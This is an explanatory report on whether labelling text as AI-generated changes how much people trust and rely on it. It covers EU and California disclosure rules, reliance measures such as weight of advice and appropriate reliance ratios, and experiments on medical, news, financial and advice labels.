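# Does telling users that a reply came from AI change how much they rely on it?

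## What AI labels are and how reliance is measured

An AI label tells people that AI produced a text or that they are talking to an AI. It can be a line at the top of an email, a badge beside a chat window, the opening words of a phone call or a chatbot's greeting. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluently about almost any subject but sometimes get the facts wrong. The European Union and a growing number of US states require labels in certain settings, partly because lawmakers expect people who know they are dealing with a machine to judge its words more sensibly. Researchers test this by showing people the same text with different labels, or with none, and recording what they think of it and what they do with it.

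### Three statements that are easy to confuse

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) include the sample wording "You are interacting with an AI system." This is a pure AI label, meaning that it identifies the source but gives no information about whether the answer is right.

An error warning is a statement that the AI may be wrong or has a specific fault. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) used one in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, an experiment on ways to make people more careful with chatbot advice. It began "Remember to verify this information" and then explained that the chatbot might not know the user's full situation. The same sentence appeared under every piece of advice, good or bad.

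An uncertainty display shows how likely a particular answer, or part of it, is to be right. It can use words ("I'm not sure, but"), a percentage or colored highlighting. Bo and colleagues also tried highlighting, based on the probability a language model assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word) as it writes. They shaded a token red if its log probability was below −1, which corresponds to a probability of about 37%, and pink if it was below −0.5, or about 61%. This shading reflects how probable each token was as the next one, which is different from how likely a claim is to be true.

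Some chatbots also give source citations, which are references or links offered as support for a claim. A citation gives the reader somewhere to check the claim but doesn't express doubt about it.

A company can write an AI label or a standing error warning once and attach it to every answer, whereas an uncertainty display changes from one answer to the next. Suppose a chatbot gives ten answers and two are wrong. A label on all ten doesn't help users find those two, because it looks the same on a correct answer as on a confident error, which is a wrong answer given with no sign of doubt. An uncertainty display could help users find them if the model tends to be less certain about the answers it gets wrong.

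Everyday products often combine an AI label and a warning about errors in one line, such as "AI-generated, please check important facts." An experiment that tests the whole line can't separate the effect of the label from the effect of the warning. Readers also interpret the label according to what they already believe about AI. Someone who thinks chatbots are unreliable takes "this is AI" as a warning about errors, while someone who thinks computers are better than people at arithmetic may take it as a recommendation.

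### What the law requires

The main European rule is Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which became applicable on 2 August 2026. Paragraph 1, as published on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, requires providers (roughly, the companies that offer AI systems under their own names) to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are interacting with an AI system. Under paragraph 5, this information must be clear and distinguishable, and must come no later than the first interaction. Paragraph 4 requires organizations that use AI to write text informing the public on matters of public interest to disclose this, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

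The duty in paragraph 1 has two exceptions. One is for systems that the law authorizes for detecting or prosecuting crime. The other, which matters more here, lets providers omit the label where the AI's involvement is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect," given the circumstances. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines limit this second exception to cases that leave almost no doubt. Under them, a coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, but a helpdesk chatbot whose replies customers may take for a person's does not. The Commission expects one prominent notice before the first exchange to be enough in most cases, with periodic reminders in riskier ones such as health advice, financial advice and AI companions. A notice that appears only in the terms and conditions is not enough, nor is a general line such as "Services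 on this website use AI."

The EU amended the AI Act shortly before Article 50 took effect, through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an alert from the law firm White & Case. In the consolidated text of Article 50, only paragraph 7, on codes of practice, is marked as amended, so the chatbot duty stands as originally passed. A grace period until 2 December 2026 covered only machine-readable marking, the hidden signals that let software detect AI output, and only for systems already on the market before August, according to the European Commission's page *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

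The California Legislature's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology laws. It applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. The operator must give a "clear and conspicuous" notice that the chatbot is not human, but only if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was. Users the operator knows are minors must always get the notice, along with a reminder at least every three hours in a continuing conversation. The law excludes bots used only for customer service, whereas the European guidelines list customer-support chatbots among the systems in scope.

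A European provider must tell users they are dealing with AI unless that is obvious, while a Californian operator must notify adults only if the chatbot would mislead them into thinking it is human. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, reported that twelve US states had passed similar laws on companion chatbots by September 2026, though nine of the twelve take effect only in 2027.

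Article 50(1) and the notice in SB 243 both concern whether the user is talking to an AI or a person. Neither requires a company to say that the chatbot makes mistakes or to mark its doubtful answers. But the European Commission's web page introducing its guidelines, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, lists among the intended benefits that people will "calibrate their trust and reliance on AI."

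### Trust and reliance

Researchers measure trust and reliance separately. Trust is what a person says or feels about a source's reliability. Experimenters usually measure it with ratings, such as asking people how strongly they agree, from 1 to 7, that a chatbot's advice seems accurate. Reliance is what a person does with the advice, such as changing an answer to match it.

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, describe trust as a psychological state in which a person is willing to be vulnerable because they expect good things of another's actions. Trust shapes the intention to rely, but actual reliance also depends on other pressures, including the wish to save time, reduce work or avoid risk, so the link between trust and reliance is not linear. A student with a deadline in ten minutes may paste in a chatbot's answer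 despite thinking poorly of it, while a nurse who thinks well of the same chatbot may still look up a dose because a mistake could hurt someone. A label that lowers trust ratings by half a point may therefore leave behavior unchanged, and evidence about ratings can't replace evidence about reliance.

Overreliance means following AI advice when it is wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues cite, for example, lawyers who filed a court brief containing six citations to cases that a language model had made up. Underreliance means rejecting advice that is right, and appropriate reliance means following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. A label that made everyone stop using the chatbot would eliminate overreliance but cause a great deal of underreliance, so readers need to know how much right advice people rejected as well as how much wrong advice they followed.

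### Answering twice

Someone who gives the same answer as a chatbot may have copied it or already known it. To tell these apart, many experiments use a two-stage design. The participant answers a question alone, sees the advice, then answers again. Any change between the two answers is evidence of reliance.

Bo and colleagues also required a first answer partly to engage participants, since people paid to take part in a study have little stake in its questions. They warn that showing the advice together with the question can produce artificially high overreliance. Outside the laboratory, though, many people ask a chatbot before they have thought about the question at all. The two-stage design fits a student checking finished homework better than one who never started it, and it may understate how much the second student relies on AI.

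For questions with a numerical answer, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose someone guesses that a jar holds 400 beans, sees a chatbot's estimate of 600, and changes the guess to 500. The weight of advice is (500 − 400) / (600 − 400), or 0.5, because the person moved halfway from the first guess to the chatbot's estimate. A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means the person adopted it in full. The value is negative when someone moves away from the advice and above 1 when someone overshoots it.

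The measure can give extreme values when the first guess is close to the advice, because the denominator is then small. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, one participant went from 600 to 4,480 after receiving advice of 544, which gives a value of −69.3. A few such values would distort an average, and the researchers dropped those above 5 or below −5.

An average can also hide differences between people. A mean of 0.5 could come from a group in which everyone moves halfway toward the chatbot's answer, or from one in which half the people copy it and half ignore it. The share of people who "relied" on the advice depends on the threshold the researcher chooses. Bo and colleagues found reliance in 79.7% of estimates when any real movement toward the advice counted, and in 32.7% when only near-total adoption counted.

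A more serious limitation is that weight of advice doesn't measure whether the advice was good. The person who moved from 400 to 500 scores 0.5 whether the jar held 600 beans or 300. If a label lowers the average weight of advice, people are relying on the advice less, but we can't tell from the average whether they are discounting wrong answers in particular.

### Telling right advice from wrong

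For that, researchers need to sort the advice by quality. They set aside the cases in which a person's first answer already matched the advice, since there was then nothing to decide. In the remaining cases the person either followed the advice or kept to their own answer, and doing so was either right or wrong. Three figures summarize the results, in the notation that Bo and colleagues use:

- RLR (relative LLM reliance) is the share of right advice that people followed. A low value means underreliance.
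- RSR (relative self-reliance) is the share of wrong advice that people rejected. A low value means overreliance.
- ARR (appropriate reliance ratio) is RLR / (1 − RSR). Since 1 − RSR is the share of wrong advice that people followed, ARR compares how readily they follow right advice with how readily they follow wrong advice.

An ARR of 1 means that people follow advice equally often whether it is right or wrong, and a higher ARR means that they have some ability to tell the difference.

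In an invented example, people who see no label follow 80 out of 100 pieces of right advice and 60 out of 100 pieces of wrong advice. RLR is 0.80, RSR is 0.40, and ARR is 0.80 / 0.60, or 1.33. When a company adds a label, people follow a quarter less of both kinds, 60 pieces of right advice and 45 of wrong. The label has cut overreliance by 25%, but ARR is 0.60 / 0.45, which is still 1.33, because people have become warier without getting better at spotting errors. This is blanket distrust, a fall in trust or reliance that is about the same for right and wrong answers.

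Blanket distrust leads people to reject right advice as well as wrong advice, so how much harm it does depends on how often the AI is right. In the example, where half of the advice was right, people made the right decision about it 120 times out of 200 before the label (80 followed correctly, 40 rejected correctly) and 115 times after it. If the chatbot were right in 900 cases out of 1,000, the label would lead people to reject 180 more pieces of right advice and only 15 more pieces of wrong advice. This label would improve decisions overall only if the chatbot were wrong in more than 57% of cases. Many experiments make half of the advice wrong on purpose to have enough errors to study, so their overall accuracy figures don't apply to a product that errs much less often.

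A label could have any of four results. The table gives a made-up version of each, starting from the same unlabeled group.

| Result of the label | Right advice followed (of 100) | Wrong advice followed (of 100) | RLR | RSR | ARR | Right decisions (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect (same as no label) | 80 | 60 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.33 | 120 |
| Less overreliance, right advice unharmed | 80 | 45 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 1.78 | 135 |
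| Blanket distrust | 60 | 45 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 1.33 | 115 |
| More reliance | 88 | 66 | 0.88 | 0.34 | 1.33 | 122 |

Only the group that relied less on wrong advice and no less on right advice did what the Commission seems to mean by "calibrate". Its RSR is the same as that of the group with blanket distrust, so only the figures for right advice distinguish the two. A label could also increase reliance, as one would expect among readers who think that a machine knows more than they do.

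ARR can rise even when people make fewer right decisions. If people became so suspicious that they followed only 20 pieces of right advice and 10 of wrong, ARR would rise to 2, the highest value so far, while right decisions fell to 110. It is safer to read ARR alongside RLR and RSR than by itself. The phrase "about the same" is also imprecise. If reliance fell by 15 percentage points for both kinds of advice, from 80 to 65 for right advice and from 60 to 45 for wrong, ARR would rise to 1.44 and right decisions would stay at 120. Whether to call that blanket distrust is partly a matter of judgment.

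None of these three figures works for questions with no right answer. If a chatbot argues for a tax policy and a reader comes to support it, a researcher can measure how much the reader's opinion changed, but can't score the change as overreliance.

### Compared with what?

Experiments measure a label's effect by comparing two groups, but they differ in what they compare the AI label with. Some compare it with no label. Others give everyone the same text and tell one group that an AI wrote it and another that a person did. Results from these two designs can look contradictory because they measure different effects.

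Comparing labeled replies with unlabeled ones comes closest to testing a labeling law, which adds a notice where there was none. The result depends heavily on what people assume without the notice. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot, some with a prominent AI label and some with no label. Asked afterward who they had been talking to, 98–99% of people in every group, including the unlabeled one, said an AI chatbot. A notice can hardly change much by telling people what almost all of them already know. Nearly 30% of the unlabeled group also remembered seeing a label, though there had been none.

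Some rough arithmetic makes the point. Let D be the difference in reliance between people who believe a reply came from AI and people who believe it came from a human. If a share p of unlabeled readers already believe it came from AI, and the label convinces all the others, its effect will be about (1 − p) × D. With p at 0.98, a source effect of 10 points shrinks to 0.2 points, which few experiments could detect. At a helpdesk where only 40% of customers had guessed the truth, the same source effect would give 6 points. (This assumes that the label works only by informing people. It might also remind them of something they knew and weren't thinking about.)

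Comparing an AI label with a human label comes closer to measuring D itself. It suits the situation that most concerns the laws, in which people learn that the "person" at the other end was a machine. But a gap between the two labels doesn't show which of them caused it. If readers rate a piece of health advice 5.0 when it is labeled as coming from an AI and 5.6 when it is labeled as coming from a doctor, the AI label may have lowered the rating, or the doctor label may have raised it. If a group that sees no label also rates the advice 5.0, the doctor label accounts for the whole gap, and adding an AI label to the unlabeled text would not have changed the rating.

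## How much a label lowers people's opinion of an answer

*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) compared a physician label with an AI label in two experiments with 2,280 people. Participants read four short exchanges in which someone asked a health platform about quitting smoking, a colonoscopy, agoraphobia or acid reflux and got a reply. Everyone read the same replies, but a third of the participants believed a physician had written them, a third believed an AI had, and a third believed the two had worked together. The third group was right, since ChatGPT drafted the replies and a physician edited and checked them.

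In the first study, 1,050 people of about 60 nationalities rated the replies from 1 to 7. Those who saw the physician label rated the advice as more reliable (Cohen's d = 0.28) and more empathetic (d = 0.27) than those who saw the AI label. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' average ratings divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual ratings vary. A d of 0.28 is small. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who saw the physician label would give the higher reliability rating about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the label made no difference.

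Adding a physician to the AI label didn't help. Advice labeled "human + AI" was rated 0.29 lower on reliability and 0.26 lower on empathy than advice labeled as coming from a physician alone, almost the same gaps as for AI alone. The label had no effect on how easy people found the replies to understand.

The second study, with 1,230 people representative of the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity, showed the same pattern. Participants also said they were less willing to follow the advice if AI had any part in it, by at least d = 0.31. They were only rating their willingness, since they didn't have to follow any advice and the patients in the exchanges were other people. When Reis and colleagues offered a link to the platform that had supposedly produced the replies, 18.5% of the AI group and 19.3% of the physician group saved it, which is no real difference.

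Even after two years of improvements in chatbots, people find health advice less credible when it is attributed to AI than to a health professional. In July 2025, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, showed 1,502 US adults advice that supposedly came from a licensed nurse, from ChatGPT or from an "AI nurse" trained on medical data. On a scale from 1 to 5, credibility averaged 3.53 for the nurse, 3.21 for ChatGPT and 3.13 for the AI nurse, so describing the AI as a medical specialist didn't raise its credibility. The lower ratings didn't amount to distrust, since people rated the competence of both AI sources at about 4.8 on a scale from 1 to 7, above the midpoint of 4, compared with 5.6 for the nurse.

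### A penalty for AI or a bonus for people?

Neither of these experiments had a group that saw no label, so the AI label may have lowered the ratings or the doctor and nurse labels may have raised them.

A few experiments include an unlabeled group. *Label Over Logic* (2026), a study of how people judge flawed arguments, found average trust of 3.69 for a commenter labeled human, 2.93 for one labeled AI and 2.83 for one with no label. Compared with no label, the AI label hardly changed trust, while the human label raised it by 0.86 points.

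Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, found weak evidence that an AI label lowers ratings, rather than a human label raising them. They asked 641 people to rate relationship advice, half of it written by humans and half by GPT-4, under a human label, an AI label or no label. The GPT-4 texts averaged 4.13 for quality with the human label, 4.08 with no label and 3.91 with the AI label. The unlabeled rating is close to the human-labeled one, as we would expect if the AI label lowered ratings. However, the overall effect of the label was not significant at the researchers' threshold of p < .01 (p = .038).

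*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) is the largest test on chatbots, with 2,610 people and a chatbot prone to flattery and agreement. People who saw a basic AI label rated the chatbot no differently from people who saw none. In finance, *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026) compared AI-style advice correctly labeled as AI with the same advice unlabeled, on ten measures. The label significantly changed only one, making the advice seem a better fit for the person's situation (d = 0.40). With 285 participants split across three labeling groups, the experiment could easily have missed a small drop in ratings.

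None of these four experiments shows a clear drop when an AI label is compared with no label, but two others do. In Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 US adults saw made-up advertisements for family doctors. Some advertisements mentioned that the doctor used AI, and the rest didn't mention AI. Any mention of AI lowered how trustworthy people found the doctor, by d = 0.26 if the AI only did administrative work and by d = 0.32 if it helped with treatment. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) found that the label made people rate news headlines as less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false.

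Much of the difference probably comes from what people assume without the label. Someone who sees a headline or an advertisement for a doctor has little reason to think of AI, so they learn something from the label. Someone typing to a chatbot already knows, as nearly everyone did in the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr. But this is an inference from comparing separate studies, and it doesn't cover the comments or the relationship advice, where people who saw no label could have assumed the writer was a human or an AI.

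Most of these experiments also exclude people who didn't take in the label. The first study by Festor and colleagues excluded 288 of 931 participants because they couldn't correctly recall what they had been told about authorship, despite three reminders in a task of about nine minutes. Landrum and colleagues also removed anyone who failed to identify the source. The results therefore describe readers who noticed the label, and the average effect across all users of a real product is likely to be smaller.

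### What the text itself contributes

Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, separated the real author of a reply from the stated one. They took 65 questions that patients had posted on Reddit's AskDocs forum, each with a physician's reply and a chatbot's. Each of 1,454 participants read one question with one reply, and the researchers varied at random whether the label was true. These are the average trust ratings, from 1 to 5:

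| Who really wrote the reply | Label says chatbot | Label says physician |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 3.58 | 3.94 |
| Physician | 2.76 | 3.12 |

People trusted a reply 0.36 points more when it was labeled as a physician's, whoever wrote it, and 0.82 points more when the chatbot had written it, whatever the label. When both replies were labeled correctly, people trusted the chatbot's (3.58) more than the physician's (3.12). The physicians were answering strangers on a public forum, and coders who didn't know who had written each reply found the physicians' far more hurried, so the results don't show how the chatbot compares with a doctor's best work.

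Ruben and colleagues also ended up with groups of very different sizes. They recruited 2,484 people and kept those who passed several checks, including one on the stated author. Of those kept, 978 had seen the physician label and 476 the chatbot label. If the groups started out equal, the chatbot groups lost far more people, and the ones who stayed may have been unusual.

In other experiments, the label's effect had the same direction, though not necessarily the same size. In a second study by Festor and colleagues, which had 500 participants and showed a robot or human icon on every page, the AI label lowered the perceived quality of relationship advice by d = 0.26, while GPT-4's texts were rated higher than the human ones by d = 0.53. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) surveyed 142 people about health information and found that they trusted text from a language model more than text from professionals,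 but trusted text labeled as human more than text labeled as AI.

Kapadia and colleagues found the advantage reversed in finance. They kept the facts, figures and recommendation fixed and wrote each piece of advice in three styles: impersonal analysis for the AI, structured guidance based on principles for a certified financial planner, and personal experience for an online forum. Without labels, participants preferred the planner's style to the AI's on eight of ten measures, by up to d = 0.60. They weren't asked who had written the advice, so they may have reacted to the style without connecting it to AI. The researchers also designed the styles themselves, and a real chatbot can write like a planner if asked.

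Landrum and colleagues varied whether the advice matched common sense. For a patient with chest discomfort, the intuitive advice was to seek emergency care at once, and the counterintuitive advice was to treat acid reflux, because other details made a heart attack unlikely. Both versions were accurate. Intuitive advice scored 0.34 points higher on credibility. This was about the same as the gap between advice attributed to a nurse, which scored higher, and advice attributed to the two AI sources (0.32 and 0.40). Participants also rated whether the patient should follow the advice, on a scale from 1 to 4. Intuitiveness changed this rating by 0.28 points, while advice attributed to the nurse scored only about 0.15 points higher than advice attributed to AI.

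Participants rated sound advice lower because it surprised them, especially when the stakes were high, and this effect was just as strong for the nurse as for the AI sources. A chatbot that confidently tells people what they expect may gain more credibility by doing so than it loses from being labeled as AI.

### The average over two decades of experiments

*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) pooled 440 effects from experiments with 76,142 people. The average effect was d = −0.21, so people responded a little less favorably to AI than to a human. This is close to what Reis, Reis and Kunde found for medical advice.

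The 95% confidence interval for the average effect is −0.29 to −0.14, so there is little doubt that the average is below zero. The 95% prediction interval is much wider, from −1.20 to 0.78. In a new, similar experiment with a different task and a different AI, the true effect should fall inside this range about 95% of the time. The range extends from a strong preference for the human to a strong preference for the AI.

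The prediction interval is wide because the true effect differs between experiments, so larger samples wouldn't narrow it much. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about a third of them are above zero by a rough calculation, which would mean the AI label raised people's opinion of the answer. A company therefore can't use −0.21 to forecast how an AI label will affect its own customers.

The effect depends partly on whom the AI is compared with. AI scored −0.27 against human experts and 0.01, effectively no difference, against people with no special expertise, although only 83 of the 440 effects came from the second comparison. Much of the apparent aversion to AI is therefore a preference for doctors, advisers and other professionals. Customers would probably react worse to a label saying that an AI has replaced a specialist than to one saying it has replaced a non-expert.

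Emotional responses to AI averaged −0.31, more negative than judgments of its quality or competence, which averaged −0.11. Both averages were higher in experiments published from 2020 onward, at −0.17 for feelings and 0.02 for judgments of quality. People in these recent studies seem to have rated the AI's work about as highly as a person's but liked it less.

Zehnle and colleagues argue that resistance to AI is partly an artifact of how researchers study it, and report smaller effects in more realistic studies, but the separate comparisons behind this are mixed. The average effect was weaker in experiments where participants' choices had real consequences for them (−0.16, compared with −0.22 for the rest) but stronger in field studies (−0.25, compared with −0.21 elsewhere). Neither difference was statistically clear.

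The pooled experiments appeared between 2002 and 2023. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so most participants had never used a chatbot like it. Nearly half of the effects concern "algorithms", and others concern robots or self-driving cars. The decline over time may have continued since, but the nurse's lead in 2025 suggests that the gap with health professionals may remain.

News is closer to the case of AI-written text, and researchers have studied it for longer than chatbots. In *The Effects of AI Attribution, Source Priming, and Story Topic Polarization*, Waddell (2025) gave 820 people a story with a human or an AI byline. Waddell suspected that earlier studies had found no effect because readers overlooked the byline or because the topics were too dull to provoke doubt. To test this, Waddell drew some readers' attention to the author and used both a data-driven topic and a polarizing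 one. The byline still made no significant difference on nine of eleven outcomes. The human byline scored higher on the other two, authenticity and trustworthiness.

Waddell recounts that some earlier experiments on news favored the machine and others the human, and that Graefe and Bohlken's 2020 meta-analysis of 12 experiments found no difference in credibility. A later meta-analysis of 30 experiments found a small negative effect on credibility and no effect on how people rated the news overall, except that they rated social and political stories lower.

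### Why people mark AI down

One proposed cause is that readers take "AI-generated" to mean that no human was involved. Altay and Gilardi tested this by giving people different definitions of the term. According to The Decoder's *People distrust headlines labeled as AI generated*, headlines lost credibility only when readers got no definition or a strong one, in which AI did the whole job. Readers who get no definition apparently assume the strong one. The pooled data from Zehnle and colleagues fit this account, with an average of −0.28 for AI that acts largely on its own and −0.05 for AI with limited autonomy.

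Results from medicine don't fit this account well. In the second study by Reis and colleagues, participants rated a chatbot's reply below a reply from a doctor alone, even when told that a licensed doctor had revised and supplemented the chatbot's reply. In the advertisement experiment, people trusted doctors somewhat less even when the doctors used AI only for paperwork. Human oversight may reassure people when they would otherwise imagine an unsupervised machine, but not when they would otherwise have had a doctor's undivided attention.

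Another explanation is that people prefer humans in general. *LLM or Human* (2026), a study of trust in research summaries, describes an experiment by Zhang and Gosline in which AI-written advertisements scored higher on quality than human ones, but disclosure reduced their lead. *LLM or Human* attributes this to pro-human bias. The large bonus for a human commenter in *Label Over Logic* is consistent with that explanation. However, a general preference for humans doesn't fit well with the finding that AI does as well as non-experts on average. The preference may matter most when human contact is part of what people want. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* summarizes nine studies of emotional support by Rubin and colleagues, with 6,282 people, which found that identical AI-written replies felt more empathic and supportive when people thought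 a human had sent them.

Doubts about AI's care and competence are hard to separate. Reis and colleagues suggest that people may associate physicians with care and respect, find AI dehumanizing, or suspect that it will ignore what is unique about them ("uniqueness neglect"). Their experiments didn't test these explanations against each other. In the nurse experiment, people rated the AI sources lower on competence and benevolence by similar amounts, so they seem to have both doubts.

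In the pooled data, the penalty for AI shrinks with evidence of good performance but doesn't quite disappear. AI averaged −0.53 in experiments that presented it as worse than the human, −0.23 where the two performed equally well, and −0.11 where it performed better, though the last figure is too uncertain to tell from zero. The penalty at equal performance suggests that doubt about competence isn't the only cause.

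Part of the penalty falls on the person who used AI rather than on the text. *LLM or Human* cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which disclosing AI use lowered trust in people and organizations because their conduct seemed less legitimate. It also cites work by Rae in which readers trusted the text as much as before but thought its creator less qualified and less hardworking. This matters to a doctor, a journalist or a colleague who sends an AI-written email. A chatbot's own reply has no human author for readers to think less of, which is another reason to expect a smaller drop there.

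Not everyone rates AI lower. Landrum and colleagues asked people whether they agreed with statements such as "home remedies are often better than those prescribed by a doctor." The more they agreed, the more competent they thought the AI nurse was (r = 0.18, a weak correlation), but they did not rate ChatGPT as more competent. For people who distrust doctors, a label saying that medical advice came from a specialized AI could slightly raise their opinion of the advice.

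## Whether people take less advice when they know it came from AI

People who rate an answer slightly lower because it is labeled as AI may still follow it. Psychologists were studying how people use advice from computers well before chatbots became common, and two of the best-known papers seem to contradict each other.

In *Algorithm aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to forecast how well business students would do, using details from the students' applications. Some participants first saw a statistical model's forecasts and how far off they were. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or on a person's, usually their own. People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even though it made smaller errors than they did. The researchers called this algorithm aversion.

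In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) had people estimate quantities, such as a person's weight from a photograph, and then showed them advice. Participants moved their estimates further toward the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from people.

These results are compatible because the participants were in different situations. Dietvorst's participants had seen the algorithm make mistakes, and most chose between relying on it and relying on themselves. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, and they received advice from an algorithm or from strangers. A person can prefer their own judgment to an algorithm's and still prefer an algorithm's to a stranger's. Logg and colleagues' experiments are closer to a test of a label because only they varied the stated source. Dietvorst's experiments are better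 evidence about what happens after users see a machine make a mistake.

The task and the wording matter too. *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024) cites research by Castelo and colleagues in which people avoided algorithms more for subjective tasks than for objective ones. *Overtrust in Algorithms* (Schreck, Klingbeil and Grützner, 2023) cites work by Hou and Jung, who got opposite results by changing only how they described the human and the algorithm.

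### The same advice under two labels

In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) gave people identical advice labeled as human or AI and paid them a bonus for accuracy. The main experiments had 436 US participants, each of whom did one of four tasks. For each of 32 questions, participants placed a slider between two possible answers, saw the advice and then answered again. The advice was really the average answer of about 50 earlier participants, with some random variation added. The researchers told both groups that the source was 80% accurate.

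| Task | Expected to do better | Responses changed, human label | Responses changed, AI label | Accuracy gain, human label (points) | Accuracy gain, AI label (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date a painting | AI | 46.0% | 52.3% | 7.1 | 11.8 |
| Identify a city from a photo | AI | 48.2% | 54.5% | 3.7 | 6.2 |
| Guess income from census data | AI | 41.8% | 47.5% | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| Spot sarcasm on Reddit | Average person | 39.8% | 34.0% | 3.3 | 3.3 |

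The AI label raised the share of answers people changed by about six percentage points in three tasks and lowered it by about six in the fourth. The direction matched what participants expected of AI. When people changed an answer, they moved about as far toward the advice under either label.

A response counts as "changed" here if the person moved the slider by at least 3.5% of its width, so this includes people who only became surer of the same answer. People's initial confidence mattered more than their views on AI. In Vodrahalli and colleagues' statistical model, the odds of changing a response were about 30% higher for people with one standard deviation more faith in their source, and about 44% lower for people one standard deviation more confident in their first answer.

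The link with people's expectations is also less certain than the table suggests. When Vodrahalli and colleagues repeated the painting task and described the same advice as 65% or 95% accurate, people with more faith in the source were no longer more likely to change a response. A label may matter less when people have other information about how good the advice is.

The label had no apparent effect on experts. In the same project, 37 dermatologists decided whether to biopsy a skin lesion, with advice from a real AI model that was right 83% of the time. They changed 29.7% of their responses when the advice was labeled as AI and 29.8% when it was labeled as human. Their accuracy rose by just over six percentage points in both groups. The dermatologists were not paid, and the advice labeled as human was attributed to an anonymous stranger, whereas a doctor would normally consult a colleague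 they knew.

People can take advice because it gives them an excuse, as well as because they think it's accurate. Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023), in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, tested this with 1,817 people who rolled a die in private and reported the result. Reports were worth from £0.50 for a one to £3 for a six, and one participant in ten received the money. The researchers couldn't check any single report, but honest reports would average 3.5, so a higher average meant that some people had lied.

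Before reporting, most participants read a short text that encouraged either honesty or lying. Some texts came from other participants and some from GPT-J, an early open-source language model. Half of these readers learned which source had produced their text, and the other half learned only that there was a 50% chance of each.

People who read no advice reported 3.98 on average. AI-written encouragement to lie raised the average to 4.59 among people who didn't know the source and 4.61 among those who did. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between those two groups is −0.24 to 0.29, so knowing the source could have undone at most about 40% of the increase. AI-written encouragement to be honest had no clear effect.

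The disclosure gave people information they lacked. Of the 803 readers who didn't know the source, 401 guessed it correctly, about what chance would produce. The result therefore can't be explained by people already knowing the source, as the weak effect of a label on a chatbot might be. Leib and colleagues found that people assigned an AI adviser about as much responsibility for their report as a human one. If readers wanted permission to lie, they had little reason to care how competent the adviser was.

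### When an AI label increases reliance

Fu and Hanaki found a much larger preference for AI. They asked 87 students at the University of Osaka to read 30 Japanese news articles and estimate what percentage of each a human had written. An older language model, GPT-2, had written the rest. The students then saw an estimate from ChatGPT or from a fellow student and could revise their own. They could earn up to 2,300 yen extra, depending on the accuracy of one randomly chosen answer.

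On average, the students moved 59% of the way toward ChatGPT's estimate but only 33% of the way toward a fellow student's (weights of advice of 0.592 and 0.326). The two sources were almost equally accurate on average, at 0.721 and 0.719 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But their estimates weren't identical, so the numbers ChatGPT gave could partly explain why students moved further toward them. The students may also have thought an AI would be especially good at spotting AI-written text.

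Fu and Hanaki ran more sessions in 2025, with 133 students. The weight of advice was again higher for ChatGPT (0.505) than for students from the earlier sessions (0.322). A group that received estimates from linguists gave them a weight of 0.551, significantly more than ChatGPT received, although the linguists' estimates were slightly less accurate on average (0.69) than ChatGPT's. The linguists had no financial incentive to be accurate.

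The weight students gave ChatGPT's advice fell from 0.592 in the 2023 and 2024 sessions to 0.505 in 2025, although the 2025 students reported using ChatGPT more often. Fu and Hanaki suggest that beliefs about AI's ability to detect AI text had changed. But the 2025 sessions also involved different students, and a questionnaire had been moved from the end of the experiment to the beginning.

Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024), in *Trust and reliance on AI*, found that merely knowing advice came from an AI made people overrely on it. The design, which Schreck and colleagues had described a year earlier, uses a trust game with real money. One player can keep a sum or hand all of it to a second player. If the first player hands it over, the sum triples, and the second player either keeps everything or returns half. Handing over 10 euros therefore brings back either 15 euros or nothing, so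 it pays on average only if the chance of a return is above two-thirds.

In one round, the first player receives advice that supposedly comes from an expert or an AI and draws on the second player's past behavior. Because nobody can know in advance what the second player will do, the researchers looked for overreliance in cases where people followed advice that went against both the second player's record and their own judgment. This is weaker evidence than showing the advice was wrong, but it does show people setting aside good reasons to doubt it.

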